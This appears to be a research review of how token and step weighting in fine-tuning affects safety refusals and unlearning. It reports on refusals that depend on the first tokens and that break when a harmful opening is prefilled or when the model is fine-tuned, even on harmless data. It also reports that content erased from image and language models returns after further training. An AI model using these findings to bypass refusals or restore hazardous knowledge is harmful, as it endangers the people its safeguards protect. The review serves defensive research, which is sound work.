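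The closest work is *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which controls the KL divergence at each token to better balance alignment and diversity. Of the ten token-level methods that *TD-DPO* (2026) lists, it is the only one described as a remedy for lost diversity. But it changes the constraint on the model as well as how much each token counts in the preference signal.

The missing experiment would train the same starting model several times on the same preference pairs, changing only the token weights, and compare how much the answers vary in wording, content and viewpoint at equal preference scores. Temporal-decay DPO would be worth testing because it gives the most weight to the opening tokens, where aligned models have the fewest likely options left. It may protect later tokens from change but still make the answers more alike.

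## Does safe behaviour depend on the first tokens, and can weighting protect it?

In chat models that answer without reasoning first, refusing a harmful request depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. Later fine-tuning can weaken refusals by changing those tokens. Constraining them more tightly than later tokens during fine-tuning has protected refusals well in some models and poorly in others. This evidence is about models' behaviour rather than their knowledge.

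### Refusals a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models trained to refuse harmful requests with their base models. The training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the answer, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment.

Faced with 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then supplied such openings to the base models, which had had no safety training, and let them finish the answer. The table gives the share of harmful answers:

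| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied opening, the chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Supplying a five-word refusal as the opening removed nearly all of the difference between the base models and the chat versions, with no change to the weights. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who decline a request seldom go on to fulfil it.

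They also measured how far the two models' predictions differed at each position *k* of a harmful answer $y$ written in advance:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\left[\,\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<k})\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<k})\,\right]$$

The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

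### Why ordinary training stops there

Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request with probability 0.5 and, once it has begun, finishes the harmful answer with probability 0.9. The probability of a complete harmful answer is then 0.45. If training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the probability of a complete harmful answer falls to 0.0009, although the model is still just as likely to finish a harmful answer once it has begun.

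Ordinary training does little to change the second probability. People writing refusals for SFT don't normally start to comply and then break off. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal and seldom abandons it, there are few harmful continuations to penalise. In the example, only one answer in a thousand would contain one.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned this argument into a theorem. Let $h_k$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first *k* tokens. The gradient of the average harm is then

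$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_k,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})\big)\right]$$

where the covariance runs over the possible choices of token *k*. If every choice leaves the expected harm the same, that position contributes nothing to the gradient. Young measures a position's "harm information" by the average squared change in $h_k$ there, and these amounts add up to the total variance of the harm. For example, say that half of a model's answers open compliantly and 90% of those turn out harmful, compared with 10% of the rest. The total variance is 0.25, and the opening accounts for 0.16 of it.

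Young also proves that, when the penalty on harm is weak, each position's divergence from the base model is limited by its harm information. That matches the measured decline. But the gradient is exactly zero only where earlier tokens fully determine the harm. The analysis also treats each position as if it had its own parameters, whereas real models share parameters across positions.

SFT and DPO learn from given answers, so they need a separate explanation. A token's pull on its own logit is $1 - p_y$, as shown earlier, and a base model that has read the opening of a refusal expects most of the rest. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove that if the base model is nearly certain of the later tokens, the gradients at those tokens become small. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities of later tokens rose sharply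 after the opening, but only to around 0.5. The pull at a later token would still be about half its maximum, so this mechanism explains a tilt towards early tokens better than a near-total concentration on them.

The preference data can also affect how far into an answer the training reaches. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, moving from easy pairs to hard ones and updating the reference model between stages. Compared with ordinary DPO, this extended the effect of the training beyond the first few tokens and lowered the rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar tests by 13.6 percentage points. They did not change the DPO loss or its token weights.

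### A separate constraint for each position

Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken refusals, and it changes the model's predictions most at the early tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore designed an SFT loss that limits change at each position separately:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_k}\, \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_k \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

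Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the aligned model before the new training, and $\beta_k$ sets the strength of the constraint at position *k*. The gradient at each token is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

$$w_k = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_k \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})}\right)$$

This step weight is 1 before training and shrinks as training makes the target token more likely. If training raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1, the weight falls to 0.89 with $\beta_k = 0.1$, to 0.48 with $\beta_k = 0.5$ and to 0.02 with $\beta_k = 2$. Confidence-based weights instead depend on how confident the model is, regardless of how much training has changed it.

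The limiting cases show what $\beta_k$ controls. For small $z$, $\log \sigma(z)$ is approximately $-\log 2 + z/2$. As $\beta_k$ approaches zero, each term therefore becomes $-\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$ plus a constant, which is ordinary SFT. As $\beta_k$ grows very large, the term approaches

$$2\max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})\big)$$

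The model is then penalized for making a target token less likely than before, but not rewarded for making it more likely. If any token can appear as the target, the model can avoid every penalty only by keeping the reference model's probabilities, because raising one token's probability means lowering another's.

Qi and colleagues set $\beta_k$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, because the constraint has no effect until the model has moved. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests before the new training:

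| New task | Harmful answers, SFT | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, before | Task score, SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint reduced performance only slightly on the first two tasks but removed about a quarter of the improvement in maths. When the training data was designed to break the refusals, SFT led to harmful answers 80% to 91% of the time, compared with 5% to 11% for the constrained version.

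On the harmless tasks, however, most of the improvement came from the gradual start. Ordinary SFT with the same gradual start gave harmful answers only 2.9% to 3.8% of the time, almost as rarely as the constrained version. Without the gradual start, the constrained model's rate after the summarising task was 23.1%, no better than plain SFT's.

The constraint was necessary when the data were harmful, since a gradual start alone still left rates of 45% to 89%. Its placement also mattered, as a weak constraint at every position ($\beta_k = 0.1$) left rates of 42% to 86%. A strong constraint at every position ($\beta_k = 2$) kept the model safe but cut its maths score to 2.1, far below its starting value.

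### Constraining safety tokens wherever they occur

A constraint on the first five positions protects whatever tokens appear there, even those unrelated to refusing. PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), instead constrains particular tokens at every position of the answer.

To find the tokens, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions safely. At each position, they subtracted the base model's probability for every token from the aligned model's, then kept the 50 tokens with the largest average difference. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and the comma. When they added 5 to the logits of these 50 tokens in the base model, its rate of harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they gave random tokens the same boost, the rate was 35.0%.

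PACT adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{v \in S} \tilde p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{\tilde p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}{\tilde p_\theta(v)}$$

where $S$ is the set of safety tokens, $N$ is the number of answer positions, and $\lambda$, set to 3, is the strength of the penalty. The two probabilities at each position cover only the safety tokens, and $\tilde p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives extra weight to those with the largest differences.

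Because its alignment is shallow, the reference model becomes less likely to refuse once it has processed part of a harmful answer in a training example. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in a second set of reference predictions, made without the user's prompt. They give these predictions the most weight at the early positions and less later in the answer.

They compared PACT with the position-weighted constraint on newer models, training on school maths with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The table shows the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

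| Model | Before | SFT | Position-weighted | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

The position-weighted constraint gave much less protection than in the original experiments. Qwen2.5-7B also did not improve at maths with it, scoring 56.0 compared with 56.6 before training, while PACT raised the score to 80.9. Different training settings may partly explain the weaker protection. For example, Wang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters in batches of two, whereas Qi and colleagues used batches of 64.

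An ablation on news classification shows that the choice of tokens explains only part of PACT's success. A KL penalty on the whole vocabulary left the HarmBench rate at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens by importance lowered it further, to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from the second set of reference predictions. Reducing their share at later positions improved one safety score and worsened two others.

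### Carrying refusals deeper

Both constraints preserve the refusals a model already has. The other remedy that Qi and colleagues tested trains the model to return to a refusal after a bad start. It uses a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and minimises

$$L = -\,\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, h_{\le k})\right] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

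where $h_{\le k}$ is the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer. Half of the time *k* is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$, to preserve its general usefulness, and $\alpha$ is 0.2.

Weighting ordinary refusal data could not do the same, because a weight multiplies the loss on tokens only in contexts that the data contain. Ordinary data contain no examples of a refusal partway through a response that has begun harmfully.

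After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat diverged from its base model at later tokens too. When an answer already contained 5 to 40 tokens of harmful text, the model went on to give a harmful answer 3–5% of the time, compared with 42–57% before the training. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The deeper refusals also lasted better: after ordinary SFT on the summarising task, the model gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time instead of 23.4%. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data still raised the rate to 55% in one test. Some of the improvement could come from the extra safety training rather than the depth of the refusals, and a control run with only ordinary refusals would separate the two effects.

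Young proposes a related objective with an explicit weight for each position. It rewards the model for choosing a token that starts a recovery, such as "Sorry", and multiplies the reward at position *k* by $\gamma^{k-1}$. If $p_0$ is the base model's probability of choosing such a token, the ideal probability after training, at positions where the harm is already settled, is

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\,\gamma^{k-1}\right)$$

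where $\mu$ sets the strength of the reward. With $p_0 = 0.01$, $\mu = 5$ and no decay ($\gamma = 1$), the probability of recovery is 60% at every such position. With $\gamma = 0.98$, it drops to about 2% by the hundredth token. Even a mild decay can therefore make the protection shallow again.

### Newer models

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether newer models recover from a harmful beginning. In models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, 25 tokens of harmful text lowered the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer harmful beginnings, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. Training with deeper refusals, of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed, partly solved the problem in Gemma 2 9B. After 500 harmful tokens, the model refused 47% to 61% of the time, compared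 with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more time to decide whether to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that four such models made little use of that time. A simple classifier could predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the token itself did far worse. The decision was thus largely made before any visible reasoning, and it rarely changed after the first fifth of it.

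Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, give the reasoning a larger role, partly because they looked closely at requests for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. For those requests, the opening sentence often determined the outcome in a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which its developers had trained to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually.

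Safe behaviour can also break down at the end of a model's reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes partly aligned models that keep an internal signal to refuse through most of their reasoning, then lose it in the last few tokens before the answer. In such models, a constraint on the first five output tokens would cover the start of the reasoning but miss the point where the signal is lost.

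Two methods from late 2026 show that the changes from safety training need not be concentrated in the first tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding, and the changes spread across the assessment and peak near the decision. This peak fits Young's account, in which training acts where the outcome is still open. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains safety through the model's reasoning, and its divergence from the base model stays high throughout the output on safety prompts but very low on general ones. But divergence measures how much a model has changed, so a high value does not by itself mean that the model will recover from a bad start.

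### Refusing and knowing

None of these experiments shows that a model lost or kept dangerous knowledge. The supplied apologies made the base models safer without teaching them anything. Similarly, a chat model that stops refusing after training on chat summaries has stopped suppressing what it could already produce, and has not learned anything dangerous from the summaries. The safety tokens in PACT support this reading, because words like "I" and "cannot" are part of how a model refuses and carry no hazardous content. Removing hazardous knowledge from the weights is a separate problem.

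The ability to recognise harm can also survive when refusals fail. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the model's internal state there. From that state, a simple classifier distinguished harmful from harmless text with more than 99.5% accuracy in many model families. Inserting the marker and letting the model continue brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens, so the refusals were suppressed rather than removed, in the terms used here.

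### How predictable the loss is

Knowing that refusals depend on the first tokens helps to predict where fine-tuning will damage them, but not how badly. Fine-tuning on the summarising task raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers to 23.4%, but raised Gemma-1.1-7B's only from 1.8% to 2.0%. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmless news articles alone, its HarmBench rate rose only from 7.0% to 8.0%.

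Qi and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from a mismatch in how answers begin. Chat models habitually open harmless answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many datasets go straight to the answer. Such data contradict the model's confident predictions at the first tokens and produce large gradients there, which may disrupt refusal openings as a side effect. A developer could compute these gradients before training, but they would not be enough to forecast the damage. The gradual start prevented most of it even though the model, the data and therefore the initial gradients were the same.

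Testing early in training looks more practical. In two runs on harmless data, Qi and colleagues found that 86% to 90% of the eventual rise in harmful answers had occurred within the first ten of more than 600 updates. A safety test at that point would have revealed most of the damage, and starting again would have meant losing only ten updates.

The experiments with protective constraints all used SFT, so their results may not carry over to preference fine-tuning, but there is reason to expect a similar risk there. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the differences between preferred and rejected answers are often concentrated in the early tokens, which refusals also depend on. Because temporal-decay DPO gives more weight to those tokens, it should weaken refusals faster than ordinary DPO when the preferred answers begin by eagerly complying, and strengthen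 them faster when the preferred answers begin with a refusal.

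## Can chosen content be removed by weighting, and does it stay removed?

Choosing which steps to train can make deliberate forgetting faster or less damaging in image generators and language models. But the content often comes back after ordinary further training, so in many cases the model had only stopped producing it. It is not yet known whether better weights make removal more lasting.

In unlearning, a developer picks in advance what a model should forget, such as a private photograph or a dangerous skill, and trains the model until it no longer produces that content. This is the most direct test of whether step weights select what a model forgets, because in preference fine-tuning nobody chooses what is forgotten.

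### Forgetting at selected noise levels

Park and Park (2025), in *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning*, removed individual training images from diffusion models. The usual method raises the model's denoising error on those images at noise levels drawn evenly. Park and Park draw them from a chosen interval instead. If *t* counts the steps from 0 (a clean image) to $T = 1{,}000$ (pure noise), the probability of drawing step *t*, scaled to add up to one, is

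$$P(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-k}{t_2-t_1} & t_1 \le t \le t_2 \\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{T-(t_2-t_1)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *k* is the share of draws outside the interval. They set *k* to 0, which gives every other step a weight of zero. With an interval of 500 steps, training draws each of those steps twice as often as even sampling would. The noise fraction *s* rises with *t*, but not in proportion, so *t* = 250 does not mean *s* = 0.25.

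Park and Park base their choice of interval on earlier studies of how generation unfolds. As a picture forms from noise, its general kind is settled at around *t* = 750, and at around *t* = 250 it can converge on one particular training image. To make a model without prompts forget a face, they train between these two points, before the picture can converge on a training image. When a text prompt triggers the copy, they train from 750 to 1,000, because the prompt has the most influence at high noise. They skip the low-noise steps in both cases. In a toy experiment, unlearning at those steps damaged other samples without helping the model forget the target.

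They tested the method on six celebrity faces by adding noise to each face up to *t* = 250 and having the model restore it. The table compares three losses. SISS trains on a mixture of images to forget and images to keep. DPO treats the images to keep as preferred and the others as rejected, and KTO is a related loss that doesn't need pairs. A good result has low similarity to the original face, a high aesthetic score for the restored picture, and a low FID, which is measured on the model's pictures in general.

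| Loss | Similarity, even | Similarity, selected | Aesthetics, even | Aesthetics, selected | FID, even | FID, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 0.336 | 0.345 | 4.09 | 5.52 | 23.4 | 23.7 |
| DPO | 0.369 | 0.344 | 5.13 | 5.61 | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| KTO | 0.363 | 0.373 | 5.36 | 5.47 | 23.5 | 23.6 |

Training removed the faces about equally well with or without step selection. With selection, the picture that appeared in place of the face was better, but FID was slightly worse. Those runs also filtered fine detail out of the loss, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of steps alone. In an ablation, though, the middle steps did better than other intervals.

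Park and Park also measured how far training on one interval changed the model's output elsewhere. Each row of the next table shows squared changes relative to the change in the trained interval.

| Steps trained | Change at 0–250 | Change at 250–750 | Change at 750–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–250 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 250–750 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 750–1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

Training at high noise hardly affected the other steps, but training at low noise changed the high-noise steps considerably. A weight of zero therefore protected the low-noise steps much better than the high-noise ones. If the same holds in preference fine-tuning, methods like that of Barceló and colleagues, which train only the later, low-noise steps to preserve layouts, may protect those layouts less than intended.

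Sampling evenly also left a trace of the deletion. A model that has forgotten an image should have about the same error on it as on an image it was never trained on. In one test, the error on unseen images was 1.3 times the error on training images. After ordinary SISS, the error on deleted images was 108 times that on the remaining training images, and selection reduced the ratio to 5.8. The ordinary method had trained the model to avoid the deleted images instead of making it behave as if it had never learned them.

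### Finding the noise levels by swapping prompts

In *SPARE*, Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026) look for the right interval of noise levels separately for each concept. They train a model to respond to a prompt for the unwanted concept as the original model would respond to a prompt for a replacement. The noise levels that matter should then be those at which the two prompts lead to different pictures.

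To see when the model settles each feature, Mola and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation. Switching from "green apple" to "red apple" after five steps still produced a green apple, but switching from a fox to a dog halfway through produced a dog. In these examples, the model settled colour within five steps, well before it settled which animal to draw.

Training covers only the noise levels between two bounds. Above the upper bound, using the other prompt makes no difference to the result, and below the lower bound, switching prompts comes too late to matter. The procedure selected steps 100 to 600 for replacing one actress with another who looks similar, and steps 300 to 900 for replacing her with an actor who looks very different.

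In a preliminary test, they replaced seven artistic styles with others, using only 50 updates for each. The table gives the share of pictures that a classifier still assigned to the old style, for three of the swaps and on average:

| Style and replacement | Steps 0–600 | Steps 400–1,000 | All steps | Chosen interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, cartoon | 0% | 52% | 22% | 4% |
| Cartoon, cold and warm colours | 100% | 66% | 88% | 72% |
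| Comic etching, crayon | 60% | 72% | 34% | 46% |
| Average of seven swaps | 45% | 55% | 37% | 31% |

The chosen interval beat even sampling in four swaps, tied in one and lost in two. Neither fixed interval worked well in every swap, so a developer can't rely on high-noise training to remove every style. The test is evidence that step weights affect how quickly the old style disappears, but it didn't measure what else the model lost, so it doesn't show whether they make removal more selective.

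Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, report that training on a few early steps can be enough to remove a concept. They worked mainly with SDXL-Turbo, which can make a picture in a single step. They identified internal features associated with a concept, suppressed them, and trained one block of the network to reproduce the corrected signals, using data from single-step generation. Averaged over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, the concept was absent from 80% of one-step pictures and 69% of four-step pictures, compared with 18% and 6% for the original model. Example pictures suggest that the effect lasts for up to 30 steps.

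This result may not carry over to ordinary generators, because the first step of SDXL-Turbo does work that other models spread over dozens of steps. When Xiahou and colleagues used the standard SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, they collected training data from the whole generation process. They also did not compare early steps with an even weighting.

### Choosing which tokens to forget

In a sentence that a language model should forget, only a few tokens carry the content. Ordinary unlearning pushes down the probability of every token, including the grammar around the fact. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, look for the important tokens by hiding the nouns in the question and measuring how much each answer token's log-probability changes:

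$$\Delta_k = \big|\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid \tilde x,\, y_{<k})\big|$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the question with its nouns hidden. For a question about where an author was born, hiding the nouns might lower the probability of "Lisbon" from 0.9 to 0.05, a change of 2.9 in log probability, and that of "born" from 0.9 to 0.8, a change of 0.12. The score combines this change with the entropy at that position, weighted 70 to 30 after rescaling. The highest-scoring fifth of tokens in each text receive the forgetting update, and the rest get a weight of zero.

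Wu and Zhou tested this on two benchmarks. TOFU contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The model first learns all of them and then, in the version used here, must forget 20 authors and remember the other 180. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge, here in biosecurity and cybersecurity. A model that has lost this knowledge should score about 25%, the same as random guessing.

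The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The TOFU scores measure how readily the model reproduces the exact answers. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the material to be forgotten. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does so with a version of the DPO loss that uses only rejected answers. RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the material.

| Method | Tokens | TOFU, authors to forget | TOFU, other authors | WMDP, biosecurity | WMDP, cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
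|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.90 | 0.88 | 75.9 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| Gradient ascent | All | 0.17 | 0.45 | 49.3 | 33.6 | 56.2 |
| | Selected | 0.12 | 0.66 | 47.2 | 31.6 | 58.6 |
| NPO | All | 0.17 | 0.49 | 42.6 | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| | Selected | 0.11 | 0.64 | 40.8 | 25.4 | 61.6 |
| RMU | All | 0.14 | 0.40 | 42.4 | 30.2 | 57.5 |
| | Selected | 0.08 | 0.58 | 42.0 | 26.2 | 62.3 |

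Selecting tokens roughly halved the loss of general knowledge under NPO and RMU. The models also forgot more of the target, so a weaker update from training on fewer tokens can't explain the result. Removal was still far from precise or complete. Even the best method lost about a quarter of its score on the other authors, and biosecurity scores stayed well above chance.

### Learned weights and the shape of the loss

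Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, let the training itself determine the weights. They reason that a token belongs to the unwanted content if the model can forget it without getting worse at the material it must keep. Their method, ATWU, minimises

$$L = \sum_{\text{keep}} \ell_{\text{keep}} + \sum_{\text{forget}} z_k\,\ell_{\text{forget}}, \qquad z_k = \sigma(u \cdot h_k)$$

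where $h_k$ is the model's internal representation of token *k* and $u$ is a learned list of numbers. Every weight $z_k$ starts at 0.5. Training alternates between updating the model and updating $u$, with extra terms that push each weight towards 0 or 1 and limit how many tokens it selects.

On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, ATWU removed 95% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the authors it was meant to forget and 3.5% of its score on the others, as judged by a language model. RMU removed less of both, 87% and 1.3%. Selective forgetting was harder on RWKU, which covers real public figures whom models encounter in pretraining. There, ATWU removed 81% of the unwanted knowledge from a smaller model, Phi-3-Mini, but also 23% of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. TOFU may make selective forgetting look easier than it is, because the model learns about the invented authors in a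 separate stage shortly before it has to forget them.

Yüce and colleagues also tried weights based on the tokens' correct labels, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The net score is the percentage forgotten minus the percentage lost from the material meant to be kept.

| Token weights | Forgetting loss | Forgotten | Lost from the rest | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Saturated | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
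| Correct labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| Correct labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| Learned | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| Learned | Saturated | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| Learned | Saturated, adjusted for uncertain weights | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

The weights determine where the model forgets, but even correct labels helped little without a suitable loss. Gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Its downward push grows as the token becomes less probable, as it does for rejected answers in DPO, but gradient ascent has no shared factor to limit it. The saturated loss is $p^{\beta}\log p$, which is lowest at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, training stops lowering the token's probability at about 0.14.

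### How removed content returns

A low score on a benchmark is weak evidence that knowledge has left the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, almost to chance, by redirecting signals inside the model as it ran. Its general knowledge score fell by less than a point. The method didn't change the weights, so they still contained all the hazardous knowledge.

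For image generators, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether erased concepts return after harmless fine-tuning. They applied seven unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the models on other images of the same general type, such as different celebrities. The table shows how often four of the methods' models produced the erased concept when asked for it:

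| Method | Celebrities, after erasing | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Objects, after erasing | Objects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The new images did not show the erased celebrities, so the models could not have relearned the faces from those images, and the information must have survived the unlearning. Some models even produced an erased object when asked for a different one, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

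UCE, which directly calculates new values for the weights that connect text to image, was the exception. Its removals may last because the edit is more destructive. After UCE erased one object in the benchmark that Mola and colleagues used, a classifier recognised the model's other objects only 39% of the time. But Suriyakumar and colleagues concentrated on settings in which the models remained useful, so this can't be the whole explanation. UCE hardly removed any unsafe content in the first place, with 65% of the pictures still unsafe after erasing.

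Their analysis of a simplified diffusion model attributes the return of erased content to gradient overlap and curvature, the same two factors involved in forgetting. Some of the content returns when new training moves the parameters partly along the directions that unlearning changed. Low curvature can amplify this, because even a weak gradient can then move the parameters a long way. Gradient overlap and curvature both vary with the noise level, so the weighting used in later training should influence how much returns.

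Forgotten text can also return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning restored forgotten answers when the new sentences were similar in form to the forgotten ones, even if they concerned different people or things, but not when they covered the same subjects in a different form. An earlier benchmark had suggested that shared topic was the main cause. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that related text raises the probability of the hidden knowledge through shared parameters, but its theory covers only knowledge a model acquired during fine-tuning.

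Mola and colleagues, and Wu and Zhou, say they have not yet tested whether removed content returns. Selecting steps could make its return more likely, because an update confined to a few steps or tokens may leave the model with other ways to produce the content.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that measured suppression and removal separately. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The other rules were absent from the fine-tuning sequences, but nothing penalised them.

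The missing rules' share of the models' output soon fell from one half to almost zero. But when the input text used a missing rule, the models still predicted the next token correctly. That ability began to fail only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages showed a similar pattern when training continued on only one.

The two kinds of loss also responded differently to the learning rate $\eta$. The time until a rule disappeared from the output was proportional to $1/\eta$, and the time until the model stopped understanding it was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of understanding to random drift in the parameters. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, sped up this loss, while a penalty that pulled them back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented it.

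### What this implies for preference training

The DPO and NPO results show that preference losses can remove chosen content when the data single it out. Ordinary preference pairs don't single out content to remove, so whatever the model forgets is a side effect. The grammar experiment is therefore a closer analogy to ordinary preference fine-tuning than unlearning is, because its training had no explicit target for removal either.

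It suggests that a short preference run with a low learning rate will suppress behaviour well before it erases the knowledge behind it, and that a long run with a high learning rate carries more risk. This is an extrapolation from supervised training. A KL penalty may not slow the drift as much as the penalty in the grammar experiment did, because it constrains the model's outputs rather than its parameters. Accidental losses may also not be recoverable, even though deliberately removed content can return. Unlearning removed much of Qwen3-8B's knowledge of authors it was meant to retain, and Wu and Zhou did not test whether that knowledge could be restored.

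None of these studies directly shows that preference training removes safety-relevant knowledge, such as the ability to recognise harmful content. The closest results, described in the previous section, show that models can still recognise harm internally when their refusals fail, but they don't compare the same model before and after preference training. The effect probably depends on what the preference pairs teach. Training a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones encourages it to keep telling them apart, whereas training on pairs about tone or length does not.

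A direct test would measure how well a model recognises harmful content before and after preference training, in its answers and in its internal state. If recognition got worse, researchers could retrain the model on half of the categories it now failed to recognise and test it on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did with biographies. As with refusals, they would also need to give the same retraining to a model that never had the ability.

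## Can forgetting be predicted before or during training?

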